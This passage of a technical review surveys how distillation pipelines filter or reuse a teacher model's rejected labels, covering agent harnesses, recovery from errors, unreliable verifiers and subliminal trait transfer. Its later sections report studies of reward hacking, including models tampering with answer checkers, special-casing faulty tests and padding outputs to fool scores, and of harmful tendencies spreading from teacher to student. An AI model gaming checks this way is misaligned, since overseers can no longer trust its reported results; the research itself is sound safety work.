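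Learning from reward also has a coverage problem. On the mathematics prompts the gate rejected, the smaller student got all four answers wrong in 19.3% of groups, and the larger student did so in 10.1%. GRPO learns nothing from these groups. Their prompts were probably among the hardest, since the teacher also failed its test on them.

### When a filter removes whole tasks

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, compared filtered and unfiltered data for language-model agents. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. Their method trains a small model, the student, to work well without a specialised harness. During data collection, a stronger model reads each response the student proposes, uses guidance from the specialised harness, and either approves the response or replaces it before it takes effect. The student then trains on both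 the approved responses and the replacements.

The filter worked on complete runs, keeping one only if the final result received full marks and no execution error had occurred. A rejected run could therefore contain many good corrections, as well as student steps that the reviewer had approved.

On SpreadsheetBench, which tests spreadsheet editing, a student trained on the 487 runs that passed the filter completed 44 of the 100 test tasks, and one trained on all 691 runs completed 43. Ye and colleagues also trained the filtered version with two other random seeds, and those students completed 43 and 49 tasks. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the filter helped or harmed, even though it removed 30% of the runs.

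Ye and colleagues kept the failed runs for a chemistry task in which the student had to work out which starting chemicals would produce a given molecule. They report that training on all 500 runs gave better test results than training on the successful runs alone, though they do not give the score for the successes-only training.

Task coverage could explain the difference. The chemistry data contained one run per task, and 297 runs succeeded, so a success filter would have removed 203 tasks. The SpreadsheetBench data contained two or three runs per task, and the filtered data still covered 264 of the 300 tasks. The chemistry checker also required an exact match with the recorded answer, so a run could follow a sound procedure, such as listing candidates and checking that each was a valid molecule, but fail by choosing the wrong candidate at the end.

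### Does a success filter remove recoveries?

An agent trained only on flawless runs may not learn to recover from a mistake. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2027) warn that selecting only clean successes can remove examples of diagnosing and repairing errors. They suggest keeping a failed decision together with its correction.

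Suppose a robot's grasp works 60% of the time, and the teacher tries up to three times. In 1,000 runs, 600 succeed on the first try, 240 on the second and 96 on the third. Filtering by final outcome keeps all 936 successes, including the 336 with retries, while requiring success on the first try keeps only the 600 without them. A student that grasps as well as the teacher but never learns to retry succeeds 60% of the time instead of 93.6%.

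Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey of robot learning, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, that the effect of a success filter depends on what counts as a run. Their main example is *Scaling Up and Distilling Down* (2023), in which a language model helps generate robot demonstrations and writes a short program to check whether each task succeeded. If the check fails, the robot tries again. The filter keeps the whole successful run, including the earlier failed tries, and the student trained on these runs learned to retry too.

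Without retries in the data, the student showed no recovery behaviour, and its average success rate fell from 67.0% to 32.2%. Removing retries also changes which tasks the demonstrations complete, which may explain part of the drop.

*Harness-Zero* gives related evidence for language models. Ye and colleagues trained one student on runs a stronger model completed alone and another on the same number of runs in which the stronger model reviewed the student's work. The first student repeated an identical command at least five times in 13.0% of runs on SpreadsheetBench and 20.8% of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The second student did so in 0.0% and 1.2% of runs, respectively. The stronger model working alone rarely reached the situations in which the student gets stuck, so its runs contained few examples of getting out of them. Li and colleagues, who used DAgger to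 train software-repair agents with every label at full weight, also attribute part of their gains to better recovery.

A failed run can be useful even if the student never copies it, because it shows where the system needs new demonstrations. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study a robot's failures in a simulated copy of its workstation and develop ways to recover from them. They used the resulting demonstrations to train a recovery policy, separate from the one that performs the task. Dong and colleagues report that on four real workstations, these recovery skills raised the average success rate from 77.5% after DAgger training to 87.5%.

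### Starting from the student's mistakes

Lauffer and colleagues' *on-policy expert corrections* combine a success filter with examples of recovery. The student begins a software-repair task, and the teacher takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and works to the end. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns. The teacher then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

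When the teacher finishes the run, the filter can use the final result, which standard DAgger doesn't provide. The system keeps the run only if the final code passes the tests, and the student trains only on the teacher's part. The student's earlier mistakes remain in the text it reads, but it isn't trained to copy them.

A student with 32 billion parameters solved 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after training on 961 of these corrected runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations. It solved 36.0% when trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations instead. Adding more ordinary demonstrations to the corrected runs raised the best result to 40.0%.

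Lauffer and colleagues also removed two of the method's safeguards, one at a time. The table shows the share of problems solved by the larger student on SWE-bench Verified and by the smaller student on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark.

| Training | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Student also copies its own part of each run | 17% | 31.8% |
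| Repetitive runs stay in the data | 11% | 36.4% |

Training the larger student to copy its own part of the run removed almost all of the gain. A dataset can therefore keep a recovery without treating the mistake before it as a good example. The smaller student did not show this effect, and the paper does not establish why.

The last row covers runs that passed the tests but contained loops, which the method normally removes. A loop here means the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive commands to read files. These runs made up only 8.5% of the smaller student's data and 3.6% of the larger student's, but the smaller student did worse when they were included than with no training at all. Filtering by success alone can therefore keep harmful runs as well as discard useful failed ones.

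Later takeovers produced slightly better students. With equal amounts of data, the larger student solved 31.0% of problems when the teacher took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The difference between the earliest and latest takeovers is only eight problems out of 500, but it agrees with the robot experiments in *TILDE*, where early rescues added little because they resembled the original demonstrations.

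### Five ways to treat a rejected label

| Treatment | What the student learns from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Labels from other situations | A student that can generalise from them |
| Down-weight | The same label, with less influence | Labels that are still better than the student's own choice |
| Relabel | A successful second attempt by the teacher | A way to repeat the situation and check the result |
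| Ask another teacher | A different teacher's label | Teachers with different weaknesses |
| Learn from reward | The student's own scored attempts | A student that sometimes succeeds |

Discarding rejected labels takes the least effort, and the TGOPD results suggest that it is often good enough for a capable language model. It is riskier for a robot with few demonstrations, or when a rejected run is the only example of a task.

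Down-weighting mainly reduces the influence of one situation's labels relative to labels from other situations. If a student has ten labels for a situation and six are wrong, giving all ten a weight of 0.25 leaves the wrong action in the majority. The lower weight helps only if trusted labels from similar situations can outweigh the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues describe a method, SOD, that reduces the weight of the teacher's feedback when the gap between teacher and student grows from one step to the next, as can happen when errors accumulate. This guards against unreliable advice, but it may also weaken the labels that would teach a student to recover.

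Relabelling addresses the coverage problem more directly. A teacher who is right 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. For a teacher who is right only 5% of the time, the chance is 23%, and most of the extra attempts are wasted. The new attempt should also begin where the student ran into difficulty, as in on-policy expert corrections, because a solution from the beginning would skip that difficulty.

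A correction can be much shorter than a full rescue. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) presents SCoRe, in which the teacher corrects the student's work and the student continues from there. The paper criticizes DAgger because it "fully trusts the teacher", whereas SCoRe filters out the teacher's errors. FutureBridge-OPD, another method in Luo and colleagues' survey, has the teacher write a short stretch and checks how it affects the student's continuation. This tests whether the student can use the correction, which a successful rescue by the teacher does not show.

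A second teacher helps if it makes mistakes in different situations from the first. If two teachers are each right 40% of the time, independently, at least one of them will be right 64% of the time, though the system still needs a way to tell which. If both fail in the same situations, as copies of one language model may, the second adds nothing.

A student can learn from reward without a teacher, but how much it learns depends on its own ability. With four answers per prompt, a student that is right half the time gives both right and wrong answers on 87.5% of prompts. A student that is right 5% of the time does so on only 19%, so it learns nothing from most of its attempts.

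In some situations, the student and every automatic teacher fail. More attempts and more reward then help little, so the system needs outside help. Recova's agent asks a person to step in when it needs help, and adds the experience to the training data. Liu and colleagues found that the agent made these requests less often over successive rounds of training.

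## When does the score mislead about the teacher?

Every way of treating a rejected label depends on a score to identify doubtful labels. Some scoring errors, such as those caused by an inaccurate value function or a lucky success, tend to shrink as evidence accumulates. But if the score measures something other than what the student needs to learn, more attempts only make the filter's wrong decisions more consistent.

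### Can the teacher's confidence replace a test?

A language model's probabilities indicate how confident it is in an answer, and obtaining them takes almost no compute. *Verify Before You Distill* examined whether this confidence could replace the test in deciding when to trust the teacher. Teachers for mathematics and code each wrote ten answers per prompt for 2,400 prompts, and a verifier marked them. The researchers then compared each teacher's confidence on prompts where at least seven answers passed with its confidence on the rest.

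The measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the teacher is more confident on a randomly chosen reliable prompt than on a randomly chosen unreliable one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.73 in mathematics and 0.51 in code, so confidence was a weak guide to reliability in mathematics and barely better than chance in code.

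On prompts where fewer than half the answers passed, the teacher's most confident answer was wrong 61% of the time in mathematics and 84% of the time in code. These error rates are high partly because any answer to such a prompt is probably wrong. If the average pass rate on the code prompts was 16%, the most confident answer was no worse than one picked at random. Still, on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence concentrates the student on the answers to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, and on these prompts those answers were usually wrong.

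A checked outcome is better evidence than confidence. On code, where confidence was useless, TGOPD's gate raised average scores by 2.00 points for the smaller student and 2.25 for the larger. TrOPD, which adjusts the loss using the two models' probabilities and no verifier, matched TGOPD on code with the smaller student but scored 3.1 points lower with the larger. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using testing instead of confidence.

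### Uncertainty about a single token

A teacher may spread its probability over several next tokens because it can't tell which are good, or because several of them are good. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to distinguish these cases. Qwen3-4B served as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt contained the correct answer.

1. The student writes a solution that reaches the correct answer.
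2. The researchers find points in it where the teacher's probabilities are widely spread.
3. At each point, they insert an alternative token that the teacher favours, and the student finishes the solution without seeing the answer.
4. If these continuations usually fail, the teacher's label at that point counts as unreliable.

Only 8 of the 279 points, drawn from 61 problems, were unreliable. Four measures of the teacher's uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57, so they hardly separated those 8 from the rest. Position in the text had an AUROC of 0.83 because the unreliable points came early. With so few unreliable points, the 95% confidence interval for that AUROC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.95.

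The test may also understate how useful uncertainty is across a whole text. It included only points where the teacher was already uncertain, so the uncertainty measures varied little between them.

Liu and colleagues then trained students with less weight on early tokens. Scores rose by 1.0 and 1.1 points on two AIME competitions, or about four more correct answers in 360, and did not change on an easier benchmark. Weighting by position follows a rule of thumb about solutions in general and doesn't measure whether a particular teacher is right. It also weakens the early labels that could stop a mistake before it spreads.

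### A verifier with gaps

Suppose a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 20% of its wrong answers. The apparent pass rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the teacher's chance of passing TGOPD's two-of-three test rises from 22% to 41%. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the apparent pass rate is 0.72 and the teacher passes the two-of-three test 81% of the time. Requiring five passes out of nine raises that chance to 92%, although it would normally be a better test.

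Reinforcement learning can find such gaps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models to explain which features determined a decision. When the explanations were scored exactly, true performance on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Another verifier checked only that the listed features were enough to determine the decision. Models trained on that score padded their lists, in one case citing eight features where three mattered, and the score did not reflect the padding. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answering questions about charts was rewarded for correct formatting alone. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

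The teacher usually stays fixed while the student trains, so it cannot learn to exploit the verifier during that time, but it may have learned to earlier. TGOPD's teachers were trained with reinforcement learning. If a teacher's training used the same faulty verifier as the filter, the filter would accept demonstrations that exploit the verifier's faults.

Selecting by score can also lower quality without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used an imperfect reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find an answer, to pick the best of several answers. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the chosen answer could rise at first and then fall, because the top-scoring answer was increasingly one that the model overrated. The problem was worse when the reward model had been trained on noisy labels or little data.

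Even rare errors matter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a test environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The environment records separately whether the tests pass and whether the mathematics is right. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of their demonstrations contained tampering.

Closer monitoring of training would not expose these errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, mark and gradient. If the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the training process.

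### Safe without making progress

MEGA-DAgger's safety score rejects a stretch of driving if the car approaches an obstacle too quickly. A parked car never does. Its safety margin h stays the same from one step to the next, so its score is

σ = h − (1 − γ)h = γh

which is positive as long as the car is outside the minimum distance. A teacher that follows a slow opponent at a constant distance passes in the same way, although the student is supposed to learn to overtake.

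The method adds a speed score when it chooses between labels for similar situations. But if there is no other label for a similar situation, a cautious label stays in the dataset, however little progress the car makes.

One remedy is to measure caution and progress separately. ManagerBench, a test for language models, does this with scenarios in which a model must pursue a business goal. It measures how often the model avoids harm when people are at risk, and how often it takes the practical option when only property is at risk. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so a model that always chose the cautious option would score zero.

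In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained a teacher to be more careful about harm. It avoided harm in 56.3% of the risky scenarios, up from 50.6%, but took the practical option in only 87.0% of the other scenarios, down from 92.3%. A filter that scored only harm avoidance would have registered the improvement but not the drop in practical choices.

### Good outcomes, bad tendencies

A program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, without solving the problem. A filter with a better verifier can remove such programs. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) examined whether removing all of them also removes the tendency to write them.

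The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the faulty one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

1. An added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples.
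3. They trained the model on those examples without the added instruction.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked more often than the original, although every program in its training data was honest. When the researchers kept the instruction in place during training, hacking fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. The student learned to think about the tests without being asked to, and this apparently outweighed the honest programs that followed the reasoning. Training on the programs alone would test this explanation, but the researchers did not do this.

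Russo's result that selecting successes can't make an exactly copied policy worse assumes that the student acts in the same situations as the teacher. That assumption fails here because the teacher saw an instruction that the student did not, so the student learned behaviour that belonged to a different prompt. Many distillation systems have the same mismatch, since they give the teacher a reference solution or extra guidance.

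The effect also depended on the student. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The evidence comes from one kind of coding task and a small dataset.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, used the mismatch to reduce gaming. The researchers selected the best of 50 answers according to a score that was easy to game, and a model trained on the selected answers learned to game the score. When they added a phrase encouraging gaming to the training prompts, the trained model gamed the score less than it had before training.

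### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, which they called *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, a teacher is told to love a particular animal and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only properly formatted numbers. A student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name that animal as its favourite. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated this experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Cloud and colleagues also reported that harmful tendencies transferred through numbers, code and written reasoning.

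Their explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss and step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

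d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, the same change could have an unrelated effect, because a given weight may have a different function in each model. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument covers a single step. The argument also does not show how strong the trait will become.

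In most tests, shared starting weights affected what transferred from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base model as a skilled teacher got better at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base model did not.

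However, a preference can sometimes pass between a teacher and student that come from different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists and compared them with control students. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, and the median increase over matched controls was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points. With on-policy distillation, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

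The effect is also uneven. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw the share of one Qwen student's answers that mentioned Donald Trump rise from 0.06% to 78%, but found almost no transfer in a Ministral model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation, which trains small matrices added to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so low-rank adaptation does not seem essential. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% without it.

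The filters in the number experiments worked on content, removing badly formatted answers and references to the trait. They did not measure performance, since a list of random numbers has no correct continuation. The results therefore do not show what happens when a filter keeps only correct answers.

### Does a correctness filter stop the transfer?

*Imprinting* comes closest to testing this. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm and one more careful to avoid it. Both answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They used these answers to train students with other base models, then measured the students' harm avoidance with ManagerBench. A separate experiment used on-policy distillation.

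| Student | Training | Harm avoided, careful teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Teacher's correct answers | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Teacher's correct answers | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | On-policy distillation | 35.8% | 28.4% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | On-policy distillation | 42.5% | 33.4% |

A performance filter would have had little basis for choosing between the two teachers. They scored 74.5% and 74.0% on a general knowledge test, and the students trained on their answers also had similar accuracy. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and with those teachers the Granite student showed hardly any difference.

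Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training reduced the gap between students by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen, compared with excluding the same number of other tokens. To find the tokens, though, the researchers needed a second teacher with the opposite tendency, so they had to know which trait to look for.

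Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way during on-policy distillation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give bad advice in one area and used them to label students' answers to harmless prompts. Teacher and student started from the same model. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but harmful or untruthful answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers trained from it did so 83.3% of the time. The students' rate was 67.2% after training on varied everyday prompts and 24.5% after training on mathematics.

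Askin and colleagues also removed misaligned student answers before each training update, keeping 80–85% of all answers, but the students still ended up about as misaligned as without the filter. This was also a content filter. But TGOPD's teachers share a base model with their students, as the teachers in this experiment did, and a harmful teacher that was good at mathematics would pass TGOPD's test. Catching such a teacher requires a separate test of its behaviour before distillation begins.

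### When nobody can check the answer

When a task has no reliable verifier, as is true of many, one substitute is agreement among the teacher's own answers. *Verify Before You Distill* describes GATES, a method that samples several solutions from the teacher and treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. This works if the teacher's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose instead that a teacher gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a prompt passes when at least two of three attempts agree, it will pass with the right answer 22% of the time and with the wrong one 65% of the time. About three quarters of the prompts that pass would have the wrong answer.

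Another substitute is a second language model acting as a judge, but its verdict depends on what persuades it. In one experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used the true answers to train a critic, rewarding it when its arguments led a judge model to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, which suggests that the judge was hard to persuade even when the critic was trained to favour the truth.

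*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) trained game-playing programs with a reward model based on human judgments. People sometimes gave the wrong label, and what they wanted sometimes differed from the game's score. At times the predicted reward rose while the game score fell, especially with noisy labels. In three games, programs did much worse with a fully trained, fixed reward model than with one that kept learning from new judgments. Human scores may therefore need updating as the student reaches new situations, for the same reason that DAgger keeps collecting labels.

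When carefully checking every label would take too much work, people can audit a random sample of the labels a filter accepts. If they check 50 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error. In the reward-hacking experiment, a manual search of a dataset of about 150 examples found two or three hacks that the judge model had missed. The student still learned to hack after the researchers removed them, so an audit of a teacher's work may need to cover its reasoning as well as its results.
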